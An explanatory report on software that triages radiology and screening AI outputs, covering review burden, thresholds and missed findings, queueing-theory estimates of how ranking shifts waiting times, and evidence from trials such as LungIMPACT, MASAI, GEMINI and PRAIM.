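# Automated triage of machine-learning outputs for clinical review, and the risk of missed findings

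## Why clinicians cannot review every machine-learning output

Automated triage uses software to sort the outputs of a hospital's machine-learning models, so that clinicians review some immediately, some later or more briefly, and some never. An output here is anything a model produces about a patient, such as a risk score, a flag on a scan, a proposed diagnosis, a draft report, or a label on a message. Hospitals use triage because their clinicians do not have time to review every output and the case behind it. If the software sorts an output incorrectly, a finding that needs action may reach a clinician too late or not at all.

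### Where the outputs come from

Radiology has the longest experience with such software. Models score X-rays, CT scans and mammograms for signs of disease, often before a radiologist (a doctor who interprets medical images) has opened them. A single scan can yield many outputs. a2z Radiology AI sells triage software that covers 26 findings on a CT of the abdomen and pelvis, and the US imaging chain SimonMed has begun running it on live scans, according to a company announcement in Business News This Week (*SimonMed Announces Landmark Deployment of a2z Radiology AI’s Foundation Model*). Other models use electronic health records to estimate which inpatients are getting worse or developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Language models draft reports and replies to patients. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) divides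 radiology alone into nine stages, from ordering a test to following up the patient, and describes AI applications at every one, though research on the administrative stages is sparse.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, keeps a public list of those that use AI. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on the list up to June 2026, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025, the highest figure for any year. New versions of old devices get their own entries, and without these repeats the list has 1,195 devices. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging equipment with built-in AI that typically improves the image or automates part of the scan and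 produces no separate finding.

Authorisation only permits a product to be sold, so the list is weak evidence of what hospitals use. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* is a better guide because every UK department replied. Some form of AI was in use in 75% of departments. It helped to interpret images in 58%, ranked scans by urgency in 26%, and drafted reports in 11%.

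### The time that checking takes

A clinician who receives an output has to accept, correct or reject it. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician's role as shifting from decision-maker to AI reviewer, with the clinician as the "final filter" for flagged scans, sepsis warnings and drafted messages. Reviewing is often no less work than deciding. When a model scores a scan as normal, the only sure way to confirm the result is to read the scan, which was already the radiologist's job before the model was introduced.

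The review burden is the clinician time, or the number of cases, that review requires. If a department handles 500 scans a day, each with one output that takes thirty seconds to check, the checks take more than four hours of a radiologist's day, not counting the time needed to read the scans.

Few radiology departments have time to review every machine-learning output. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, complex imaging in England, chiefly CT and MRI, grew by 9% in a year, while the UK's consultant radiologist workforce grew by 4.3%. The College also estimates a 32% shortfall in consultants. It campaigns for more radiologists, so it has an interest in that estimate, but American figures also suggest a shortage. PhillyVoice's *Wait times for medical imaging results have doubled amid a radiologist shortage* (2026) describes a study of 2.6 million scans of patients on Medicare, the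 US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. The wait for results more than doubled between 2014 and 2023, with nearly all of the increase after 2021.

So far the models have not relieved much of this pressure. For every type of AI tool in the UK census, more than three-quarters of the clinical directors whose departments used it said it had not reduced their workload. For tools that interpret images, 15% reported more work and 13% reported less. One radiologist complained that the software "slows down my acute stroke reporting as I have to check the AI", and often concluded that it was wrong and then had to explain this in the report. These are impressions from a single year, and some departments had only just installed their tools, so savings may still come.

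Patients' messages also add to clinicians' work, though the evidence for this is much thinner. *Physicians’ Experiences Using Secure Messaging for Diabetes Management* is based on interviews with only ten physicians, who spent between two and five hours a day on messages, much of it after hours. *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI* discusses one proposed remedy, using language models to draft replies, but a draft about someone's medication is one more output for a clinician to check. According to *The Role of Measurement in Identifying High-Intensity Secure Message Senders*, message volumes are still growing, and many AI-assisted ways of managing them are still at an early stage.

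Several of the ten physicians said they left some messages unanswered. This matters for judging triage because a hospital without a filter does not get complete review either. Clinicians run out of time before they reach everything.

### The model and the filter

Two easily confused layers of software can stand between a patient's data and the clinician. The model produces the output, for instance a score of 0.83 for bleeding on a head CT scan. The filter then determines whether the scan moves to the top of the radiologist's list, stays where it was or drops off the list. Often the filter is just a threshold, the score at which a case changes from one route to another. It can also be a rule that combines several scores, or a second model that estimates how far to trust the output.

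A hospital can change the filter without changing the model. If it raises the threshold for an urgent flag from 0.5 to 0.8, the model is still as good at telling a bleed from a normal scan, but a scan that scores 0.6 now goes into the routine queue. A study of how well a model detects disease is therefore not enough to predict how many patients a filter will miss, because that also depends on where the hospital sets the threshold and what happens to the cases below it.

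Sometimes a model's score is both its finding and the basis for choosing which cases clinicians review. *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* describes a tuberculosis screening programme in Manila, where staff of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières used software that scored each chest X-ray from 0 to 100. Radiologists read and reported only the X-rays that scored above a threshold. If the software scored a diseased lung below the threshold, no radiologist saw the X-ray to correct the mistake.

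US regulators have a category for software that companies sell as a filter, called computer-aided triage and notification (CADt). CADt software analyses images and alerts clinicians to those with a suspected urgent finding, such as a blocked artery in the brain. Under the regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, the software does not mark a location in the image or remove cases from the reading queue, and the usual standard of care remains the default for every case. FDA's *Product Classification* specifies that the device gives no information from its analysis apart from triage and notification. The radiologist therefore gets only an alert or a changed order of cases, although the product contains a detection model. Alshahrani counted 86 authorisations under the product code for this software.

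### Delayed, read less closely, or left unread

Clinicians can miss a finding when a filter delays a case, leads them to read it less closely, or leaves it unread.

Ranking scans can delay the review of some, though it removes none from the list. In a department that reads scans in order of arrival, urgent and routine cases wait about equally long. When software orders the list, radiologists report the urgent and critical scans first and the rest afterwards, according to *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*. A scan that shows a real bleed but gets a low score may therefore wait longer than it would have without the software. A radiologist will eventually read it, but the patient is harmed if that happens too late for treatment to help. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes how to handle such cases as an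 open question.

Breast screening shows how a filter can make reading less thorough. The usual practice in Europe is double reading, in which two clinicians read each case independently so that one may catch what the other overlooks. A filter can send mammograms with low scores to one reader instead of two. If that reader overlooks a small tumour, no second reader will notice it. Something similar happens less formally when a radiologist skims a scan because the draft report describes it as normal. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking, makes skimming more tempting.

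When a case goes unread, like the low-scoring X-rays in Manila, a missed finding is discovered only if the patient falls ill and returns, has another test for some other reason, or is included in an audited sample. But leaving cases unread also saves the most time. Reordering a list does not shorten it, and the Royal College of Radiologists asks whether tools for interpreting and prioritising images reduce the backlog or simply reorder it. Rule-out, which means reducing or removing human reading for cases that a model scores as very unlikely to be abnormal, attracts hospitals because it saves reading time.

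### Counting the misses in 10,000 cases

Suppose a hospital puts 10,000 scans through a filter, and 100 of them show a certain disease. The prevalence (the share of cases that truly have the disease) is 1%. The filter flags 95 of the 100 diseased cases, so its sensitivity (the share of diseased cases that it flags) is 95%. It leaves 8,910 of the 9,900 healthy cases unflagged, so its specificity (the share of healthy cases that it does not flag) is 90%.

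| | Flagged | Set aside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Healthy | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,085 | 8,915 | 10,000 |

If clinicians read only the flagged scans, they read 1,085 instead of 10,000, or 89% fewer. About one in eleven of the flagged scans shows the disease, compared with one in a hundred of all the scans.

The other 8,915 scans go unread, and 5 of them show the disease. The negative predictive value is the share of unread cases without the disease, which is 8,910 out of 8,915, or 99.94%. The false omission rate is the share of unread cases with the disease, which is 0.06%, or about one in 1,800.

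Those figures look excellent even though the filter missed 5 of the 100 diseased patients, whose scans are in the unread pile. The negative predictive value and the 5% miss rate both depend on these five people, but the first is calculated over everyone the filter set aside and the second over everyone who was ill. When a disease is rare, almost any large pile of scans is nearly all healthy, so a high negative predictive value is easy to get. A filter that discarded all 10,000 scans would miss every diseased patient and still have a negative predictive value of 99%.

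The result also depends on the prevalence of the disease, which varies between clinics. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, a filter with the same sensitivity and specificity would set aside 8,150 scans, 50 of which would show disease. The negative predictive value would fall only from 99.94% to 99.4%, but the filter would miss ten times as many patients.

A hospital can miss fewer patients by lowering the threshold, but clinicians then have more scans to read. If sensitivity rose to 99% and specificity fell to 70%, the filter would miss only one diseased patient among the original 10,000 cases, and clinicians would read 3,069 scans, nearly three times as many as before.

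Real data can closely match the invented example. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, a retrospective study from Yichang, China, compared software with radiologists on 93,319 chest X-rays. Used as a filter, the software would have left radiologists with 13,515 X-rays to read. It flagged 229 of the study's 273 tuberculosis cases. The other 44 were among the 79,804 X-rays below the threshold. The negative predictive value was again 99.94%, and this time the software missed about one case in six.

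Radiologists who read every X-ray also missed those 44 cases, which fell below the software's threshold. They found only 70 of the 273 cases, and the software flagged all 70. It also flagged another 159 cases that they had missed, so the benefit of the filter would depend on whether radiologists believed the flags.

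## Ranking: what happens when urgent cases move up the queue

When software reorders a radiologist's list, some patients get a reading sooner and others get it later. How much sooner or later depends on the model's accuracy and, even more, on the length of the queue.

### How a flagged scan moves ahead

In a department without triage software, radiologists typically read scans in order of arrival, although a doctor can interrupt them to ask that a particular scan be read immediately. With CADt software, a model labels each arriving scan positive or negative for a condition, such as a bleed in the brain. Radiologists then read the positive scans first and turn to the negative ones only when no positive scan is waiting. Within each group, they read scans in order of arrival.

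Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, describe this process mathematically. They work at the FDA, and their model uses queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, with scans as the customers and radiologists as the servers. The software splits the incoming scans into two streams:

λ₊ = [π·Se + (1 − π)·(1 − Sp)]·λ

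λ₋ = [π·(1 − Se) + (1 − π)·Sp]·λ

λ is the number of scans that arrive per hour, π is the prevalence of the condition, and Se and Sp are the software's sensitivity and specificity. The first formula gives the hourly rate of flagged scans, which include diseased patients the model correctly flags and healthy patients it flags by mistake. The second gives the hourly rate of unflagged scans. Most of these come from healthy patients, but the term π·(1 − Se) represents diseased patients the model missed, whose scans wait in the slower queue with the other unflagged scans.

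The model assumes that scans arrive at random and that reading times vary around an average. It also assumes that when a flagged scan arrives, a radiologist interrupts an unflagged one to read it, then resumes. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that some radiologists prefer to finish the scan they have started. Assuming that they always interrupt gives the largest time saving the software could achieve.

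### One radiologist, 4.8 scans an hour

*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) uses the simplest version of the model as its baseline, with one radiologist and no emergency requests. Suppose the radiologist can read 6 scans an hour and 4.8 arrive. The prevalence of the condition is 10%, and the software's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

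The radiologist is busy 80% of the time (4.8 divided by 6), a fraction called the traffic intensity. A line still forms because scans arrive in clusters. Without triage, the mean wait before reading is the traffic intensity divided by the difference between the reading rate and the arrival rate. This is 0.8 / (6 − 4.8) hours, or 40 minutes.

With triage, the first formula gives (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) × 4.8, or 0.864 flagged scans an hour. That is 18% of all scans, and half of the flagged scans show the disease. Unflagged scans never delay flagged ones, so the mean wait for a flagged scan is calculated as before, with 0.864 in place of 4.8, and comes to about 1.7 minutes. The mean wait for an unflagged scan rises to about 48 minutes, including the time the radiologist spends on interruptions.

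| Patients | Share of all patients | Mean wait without triage | Mean wait with triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased and flagged | 9% | 40 min | 1.7 min |
| Diseased and missed | 1% | 40 min | 48 min |
| Healthy but flagged | 9% | 40 min | 1.7 min |
| Healthy and unflagged | 81% | 40 min | 48 min |

The average wait over all patients is still 40 minutes. The radiologist reads no faster, so the line is just as long on average, and every minute cut from one patient's wait is added to the waits of others.

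Ranking cuts the mean wait for diseased patients from 40 minutes to about 6. Thompson and colleagues judge a device by this mean, which weights the wait for flagged patients by the model's sensitivity, 90%, and the wait for missed patients by the remaining 10%. Nine in ten diseased patients wait less than two minutes, but the other tenth, whom the model misses, wait 8 minutes longer than they would without the software.

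Whether 8 minutes matters depends on the disease. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of strokes caused by a blocked major artery, in which 3.9% of patients had less disability for every 15 minutes earlier they were treated. By that measure, a gain of 34 minutes is large, and even a loss of 8 minutes matters. This assumes that an earlier reading brings treatment forward by the same amount of time.

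Moving flagged scans up the queue has a smaller effect if the radiologist finishes the current scan before turning to a flagged one. *Triage effectiveness*, which measures how well emergency departments prioritise patients, uses the standard formula for queues without interruption. With the numbers above, that formula gives a wait of about 9 minutes for flagged scans and 47 minutes for unflagged ones.

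### Why the gain depends on how busy the department is

Moving an urgent scan up the queue saves time only when other scans are waiting ahead of it. The next table varies only the number of scans that arrive, with the same radiologist and software throughout.

| Scans arriving per hour | Mean wait without triage | Flagged scans | Unflagged scans | Mean gain for diseased patients | Extra wait for missed patients |
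|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 10 min | 1.0 min | 12 min | 8 min | 2 min |
| 4.8 | 40 min | 1.7 min | 48 min | 34 min | 8 min |
| 5.4 | 90 min | 1.9 min | 109 min | 77 min | 19 min |

Flagged scans wait a minute or two in every row of the table, but the wait they avoid grows steeply as the radiologist approaches full capacity. The extra wait for patients the software misses grows too, so the benefit and the harm are both greatest in departments working closest to capacity.

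Adding staff reduces the benefit of triage. If a second radiologist joined the department in the middle row, the mean wait would drop from 40 minutes to about 2 for all patients, flagged or not, and triage could save almost no further time.

Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, tested the model against records from the University of Chicago. The hospital had installed software that flags suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, on chest CT. The researchers compared 4,694 scans taken before the installation with 6,558 taken after it. For patients who had a clot, they measured the time from the end of the scan to the first report.

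| | Before | After | Observed saving | Saving the model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min | 29.6 min |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min (not significant) | 2.1 min |

Counting scans of all types, a new one reached these radiologists every 2.2 minutes on average during working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times. The software therefore saved a useful amount of time on weekdays but almost none at night.

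Three limitations weaken the match between prediction and result as evidence. The records did not show how many radiologists were available at any moment, though staff said it was usually three or four. The predictions in the table assume three, and with four the model predicts almost no saving in working hours. The study also excluded 5,327 of the original 16,579 scans because staff had entered completion times that were later than the report times. Finally, a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes at the hospital.

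Even so, differences in workload could plausibly explain why earlier studies of clot-detecting software disagree. Thompson and colleagues list time savings ranging from a statistically insignificant 7 minutes to several days. The largest came from a study of clots found by chance on scans ordered for other reasons, where the median time to a report fell from 7,772 minutes to 148. Those scans had been waiting in a routine queue for more than five days, so there was far more time to save.

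### Urgent conditions that no device looks for

The worked example has only one disease, and a patient without it loses nothing important by waiting. A real list contains many urgent conditions, and software that looks for one of them delays patients who have the others.

An FDA team that included Thompson later extended the model to cover this. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) simulated a single radiologist who reads two types of brain scan, taking 30 minutes for each scan. Some patients have a large vessel occlusion (a blocked major artery) and some have a subdural haemorrhage (bleeding beneath the brain's outer lining). One scenario also includes patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding into the space around the brain). Each simulated device had the average accuracy of products that the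 FDA had already cleared.

A hospital with several triage devices has to decide the order in which flagged scans are read. Under what Mastrianni and colleagues call a priority protocol, the radiologist reads all flagged scans first, in order of arrival. Under a hierarchical protocol, the hospital ranks the conditions by urgency, so a scan flagged for a blocked artery goes ahead of one flagged for a subdural bleed.

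The simplest scenario has one device, which flags blocked arteries, and some patients with subdural bleeds, which no device targets. In a department running at 80% of capacity, the device saved patients with blocked arteries the most time when it was set to wrongly flag about 20% of scans without a blockage. At that setting, patients with subdural bleeds waited up to about 15 minutes longer than without the software. As the device wrongly flagged more scans, their delay grew to about 50 minutes, and patients with blocked arteries saved less time.

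When the hospital added a device for subdural bleeds, patients with blocked arteries and patients with subdural bleeds both saved time. The hierarchical protocol gave slightly more of the saving to those with blocked arteries, and the priority protocol gave slightly more to those with subdural bleeds.

The third scenario kept both devices and added patients with subarachnoid bleeds, which neither device targets. Mastrianni and colleagues ranked this condition as more urgent than a subdural bleed in the simulation. These patients still waited behind the subdural cases, in the slow queue with the healthy scans, and the choice of protocol made almost no difference to them. The paper shows the size of the delay in charts, but the formulas from the worked example approximate it well. With the paper's inputs and a department at 80% of capacity, patients with subarachnoid bleeds wait about 24 minutes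 longer on average, on top of a two-hour wait, while patients with either targeted condition wait about 100 minutes less.

False alarms can reduce this effect. The subdural device analyses the same type of scan that shows subarachnoid bleeds, and it sometimes flags one of these bleeds by mistake. When the researchers lowered its threshold far enough, subarachnoid patients waited less than they would have without the device, though subdural patients then benefited less. The same thing happened on a small scale in the final scenario, a hypothetical department with nine conditions and four devices.

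A study of only the patients a device targets would miss these delays, and Mastrianni and colleagues argue that an assessment of benefits and risks should include everyone in the queue. They have no hospital data to confirm their results, because to collect it researchers would need to identify every condition on a list and record when each scan arrived and when someone opened it. In May 2026 the FDA added their software, multi-QuCAD, to its catalogue of tools for assessing new devices, so that manufacturers and hospitals can run the simulation with their own figures.

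### What hospitals have measured

Two studies from the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center found that reordering radiologists' worklists modestly reduced delays. In the first, described by Health Imaging, researchers used software to find suspected brain bleeds on CT and tried two ways of alerting radiologists. Pop-up notifications had no effect on waiting times, but reordering the list cut the wait from 15.75 to 12.01 minutes per scan. This suggests that an alert achieves little if it leaves the order of work unchanged. In the second study, reordering reduced the mean time to a report for scans with lung clots from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI Improve Triage of CT Pulmonary Angiography Exams for Acute PE*.

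*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, a 2026 study from Changi General Hospital in Singapore, reports a much larger effect. Eight radiologists read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival and without AI. After a four-week break, they read the same X-rays again from a list that software had sorted into four levels of urgency, with a tool that drafted the reports. The mean turnaround time, from the start of a reading session to the finished report, fell from 876 minutes to 82.

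Reordering cannot explain most of that fall. It moves waiting time between patients, so if urgent X-rays had been read sooner only because they skipped ahead, normal ones would have waited longer. But turnaround fell by 89% for normal X-rays and by 94% for critical ones. The drafting tool explains part of the fall. The median time to write a report dropped from 2 minutes to about half a minute, and to 12 seconds for normal X-rays, because the radiologist often only had to approve a draft.

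Faster reporting does not seem to be enough to explain the drop in turnaround either. Each radiologist read about 130 X-rays, so saving a minute and a half on each comes to roughly three hours, but mean turnaround fell by thirteen hours. The radiologists also worked through the hospital's live list as part of their normal routine in the first session, whereas in the second they read a saved set of images assigned to them directly. The authors could not separate the effects of the sorting, the drafting and the direct assignment, and they warn that their turnaround figure is not the time a patient waits.

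Comparing critical and normal X-rays within each session shows the effect of sorting more clearly. When the radiologists read in order of arrival, turnaround did not differ significantly between the two groups. With the sorted list, median turnaround was 19 minutes for critical X-rays and 64 for normal ones. This gap of about 45 minutes is a fairer estimate of the effect of reordering, though only 28 X-rays were critical.

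### Earlier reports without earlier diagnoses

The best test of ranking so far is LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of software that looks for abnormalities on chest X-rays. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff at five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, the software notified the radiology department of suspected abnormal X-rays so that staff could report them immediately, and on the other days it sent no notification. Staff could see the software's markings on the image in both groups, so the trial isolated the effect of ranking, which the Singapore study could not do.

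| Median time from X-ray | With ranking | Without ranking |
|---|---|---|
| To report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| To CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 73 days |

Only the time to the report differed significantly between the groups. The stage of the cancers at diagnosis did not differ. With 558 cancers, the trial was large enough to detect a ten-day difference in time to diagnosis, but it could have missed a difference of a few days.

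The reports came sooner, but the patients then joined other queues. In England the median wait for a chest CT was 15 days in April 2025, so saving 13 hours beforehand changes little. National guidance recommends a CT on the same day as a suspicious X-ray. This happened for 88 X-rays in the group with ranking and 84 in the group without. An earlier, much smaller study by members of the same team shortened the time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32. Its radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious results straight to a CT scanner. The hospitals in LungIMPACT changed only the order of the list.

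The 13-hour saving may be an overestimate. X-rays typically waited a day or two for a report, so on any morning the list would have contained images from days with ranking and days without. A flagged X-ray from a day with ranking could move ahead of an older one from a day without, which would shorten the wait in the first group by lengthening it in the second.

Of the 558 people in the trial who turned out to have lung cancer, 55 (one in ten, as in the worked example) had X-rays that the software labelled as normal. Such software would leave these patients in the slower part of the queue. Radiologists saw something abnormal on 22 of the 55 X-rays. Those 22 patients were diagnosed after a median of 50 days, compared with 38 days when both the software and the radiologist had reported an abnormality, but with so few patients the difference could be due to chance. For the 33 patients whose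 X-rays both had labelled normal, the median was 177 days. Moving them up the queue would not have helped, because the radiologist also found nothing.

Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use ranking for this purpose. Their finding applies to a disease that takes weeks to diagnose, in a system where the CT scanner is the bottleneck. It provides little evidence about stroke care, where a treatment team may be waiting for the scan result. But it undermines the common assumption in studies of ranking that a faster report means faster care.

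### When much of the list is flagged

Most triage devices look for one condition, but in 2026 companies began to sell devices that look for many on the same scan. Aidoc (2026) announced in January that the FDA had cleared its software for 11 new findings on abdominal CT, bringing the total to 14. *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (Hall, 2026) describes a device from a2z Radiology AI, cleared in September, whose ten findings include appendicitis and stones in the ureter. *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (Hall, 2026) reports that the company's third device followed in November with nine more, including a perforated bowel, a collapsed lung and a fractured tailbone. The three devices together account for the 26 findings in the SimonMed rollout. SimonMed's network has more than 180 imaging centres, according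 to Business News This Week.

Broad coverage is a sensible response to the problem Mastrianni and colleagues identified, because it leaves fewer urgent conditions without a device. But every additional finding is another chance to flag a healthy scan. Aidoc gives a mean specificity of 98% for its 11 new findings, which is high for each one. If the errors were independent, about 20% of scans with none of the 11 conditions would still get at least one false flag. With 26 findings at the same specificity, the figure would be 41%. In practice the errors probably overlap, because a scan that triggers one false flag may trigger others, so the true figures are likely to be lower. Correct flags also add to the total number of flags, particularly in emergency departments, where many of the patients scanned are seriously ill.

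The single-radiologist example shows what happens as the flagged share of the list grows. The mean wait without triage is again 40 minutes.

| Share of scans flagged | Mean wait, flagged | Mean wait, unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1.7 min | 48 min |
| 50% | 7 min | 73 min |
| 80% | 18 min | 129 min |
| 100% | 40 min | – |

When the software flags half the list, ranking still helps the flagged patients, who wait 7 minutes instead of 40. But a patient whose disease the software misses waits 33 minutes longer than without triage, compared with 8 minutes longer when it flagged 18% of scans. Having a device look for more conditions therefore leaves fewer urgent patients unflagged, but the ones it still misses wait longer.

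The queue of flagged cases also becomes more mixed. If the software treats all flags alike, a patient with a perforated bowel, who may need surgery within hours, can wait behind one with a broken tailbone. A hierarchical protocol avoids this, but someone at the hospital has to rank the findings. The Singapore software used four levels, and its results show that a large category gains less from being prioritized. Critical X-rays made up 3% of the list and had a median turnaround of 19 minutes. Urgent X-rays made up 42% and had a median of 53 minutes, only 11 minutes shorter than for normal X-rays.

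All these calculations assume that radiologists can keep up with the work. If 6.5 scans an hour arrived in the worked example and the radiologist could still read only 6, flagged scans would wait less than three minutes, but the backlog of unflagged scans would grow by one every two hours. Some scans at the back may go unread for so long that the software has in effect removed them from the list, unless the hospital sets a maximum waiting time after which any scan moves up.

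## Rule-out: fewer human readers, or none, for cases that look normal

Unlike ranking, which keeps every scan on the list, rule-out can reduce the total amount of reading, because clinicians spend less time on cases with low scores. In a programme with double reading, these cases may get one reader instead of two. In the stronger form of rule-out, nobody reads them.

In an invented example, 10,000 women have a mammogram, 60 of them have breast cancer, and 6 of those 60 get a low score. The first reader would spot 4 of the 6 cancers, and a second reader would spot 1 more. If a clinic drops only the second reader for low-scoring mammograms, it misses 1 cancer that double reading would have found, and if it drops both readers, it misses 5. Both readers would have missed the sixth cancer, so that miss isn't due to rule-out. The number of cancers missed because of rule-out therefore depends on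 the readers' accuracy as well as the model's.

### From two readers to one

*Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), a registry entry, describes the plan for a Swedish randomised trial of using fewer readers. Software called Transpara gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads those that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10, which the researchers expected to be about a tenth of the total. Women whose scores are in the top 1% are recalled for further tests by default, unless the finding is an obvious false alarm. The radiologists see the score and the software's marks on suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

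If 90% of mammograms get one reading and 10% get two, as planned, the average is 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. The actual reduction was 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

To find out what the software and the readers had missed, the researchers then waited for interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*Lancet*, January 2026). The analysis included all but 19 of the 105,934 women randomised in the trial.

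| | With AI triage | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Number of interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at tumour stage T2 or above | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI triage was better than double reading or acceptably close to it. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher, given the work saved. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI triage therefore passed the test, but the result does not establish that it prevents interval cancers. The upper limit of the confidence interval corresponds to about one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened.

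Sensitivity differed significantly, mainly because radiologists in the AI group found more cancers at screening. The published percentages imply about 338 cancers found at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, while the number of interval cancers differed by only 11. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round. Others may never have caused harm, and detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis. The trial covered a single round, so it cannot distinguish between these possibilities. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) notes that the trial also used one AI system and one make of mammography machine.

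MASAI is strong evidence for the screening procedure as a whole, but it does not isolate the effect of dropping the second reader. The one radiologist who read a low-scoring mammogram could also see the software's marks, which the two radiologists in the comparison group could not. A clinic that used one reader without providing the marks could not assume the same results. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.

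### Letting the first reader decide too

In MASAI, the software chose the number of readers before anyone read the mammogram. A more cautious method removes the second reader only if the first reader's assessment matches the software's. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, modelled several versions of this method in the GEMINI study in Aberdeen. All 10,889 women had ordinary double reading, which found 106 cancers. The software, called Mia, scored the same mammograms in the background, so the researchers could work out which second readings each version would have removed.

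The researchers modelled 17 workflows. In the "triage" workflows, the software replaces the second reader whenever its result matches the first reader's, whether that is to recall or not. In "triage negatives", it does so only when both results are against recall. Any disagreement goes to a human second reader. The researchers also tried an additional reading in live use, in which radiologists looked again at mammograms that the software had flagged for recall but that double reading had not led to recall.

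| Workflow | Fewer human readings | Change in recall rate | Cancers compared with double reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, at the threshold with the highest specificity | 44% | −5.8% | 1 missed |
| Triage negatives, at a more sensitive threshold | 37% | −12.2% | None missed |
| The same triage negatives, plus the additional reading | 31% | −0.8% | 11 more found |

In the first two rows, "triage" saves a few percentage points more readings than "triage negatives", but it would have missed a cancer that routine screening found. The saving is smaller in the third row because radiologists also look for cancers that both readers had overlooked or dismissed. They took a second look at 1,345 mammograms, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, 7 of them invasive. The 31% saving assumes that one radiologist does this extra review. If three do it together, the saving falls to 19%.

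With only 106 cancers, "none missed" is a weak guarantee. A filter that misses 2% of cancers would still miss none out of 106 about 12% of the time. The researchers also could not count interval cancers, because the three-year follow-up was not yet available. They only simulated the triage, so no first reader in Aberdeen read a case knowing that a second reader might never see it.

The software could not process about one in ten of the mammograms it received, because they fell outside its intended use. A further 4,992 never reached it because of a computing error. A clinic would have to double-read these mammograms as usual, so its saving across all women would be smaller than the one in the table.

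How much human reading is saved depends partly on the choice of threshold. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, lists reductions in reading from 38% to 63% across several countries. For this reason, the reviewers did not average them. A clinic can choose a threshold by weighing the cancers it would miss against the extra ones it would find, but a large reduction in reading alone is not evidence of a good model.

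### How Germany's PRAIM study worked

The best evidence on leaving mammograms unread comes from the PRAIM study, although two radiologists independently read every mammogram in it. If either found a mammogram suspicious, they met with a senior colleague in a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, which ran from July 2021 to February 2023 and included 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German screening sites.

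The software, Vara MG, has two thresholds. Examinations that score below the lower one get a "normal" tag, which radiologists can see on their worklist before they open the images. Examinations above the upper one, about 1.5% of the total, can trigger an alert called the safety net. The rest get no tag or alert. Some of the study's authors work for Vara, which makes the software.

The radiologist first reads the mammogram without help. The safety net shows an alert only if they judge the mammogram unsuspicious and the software scored it as highly suspicious. The alert marks the region of concern and prompts them to reconsider, and they can accept or reject the suggestion.

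Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, 3,959 examinations scored high enough to trigger the safety net. Radiologists saw the alert for 2,233 of them and accepted it for 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one in eight of all the cancers found in that group; 142 of the 204 were invasive. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly too strong, because each woman had another reader who might have flagged the cancer independently. It is also unclear how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to real cancers.

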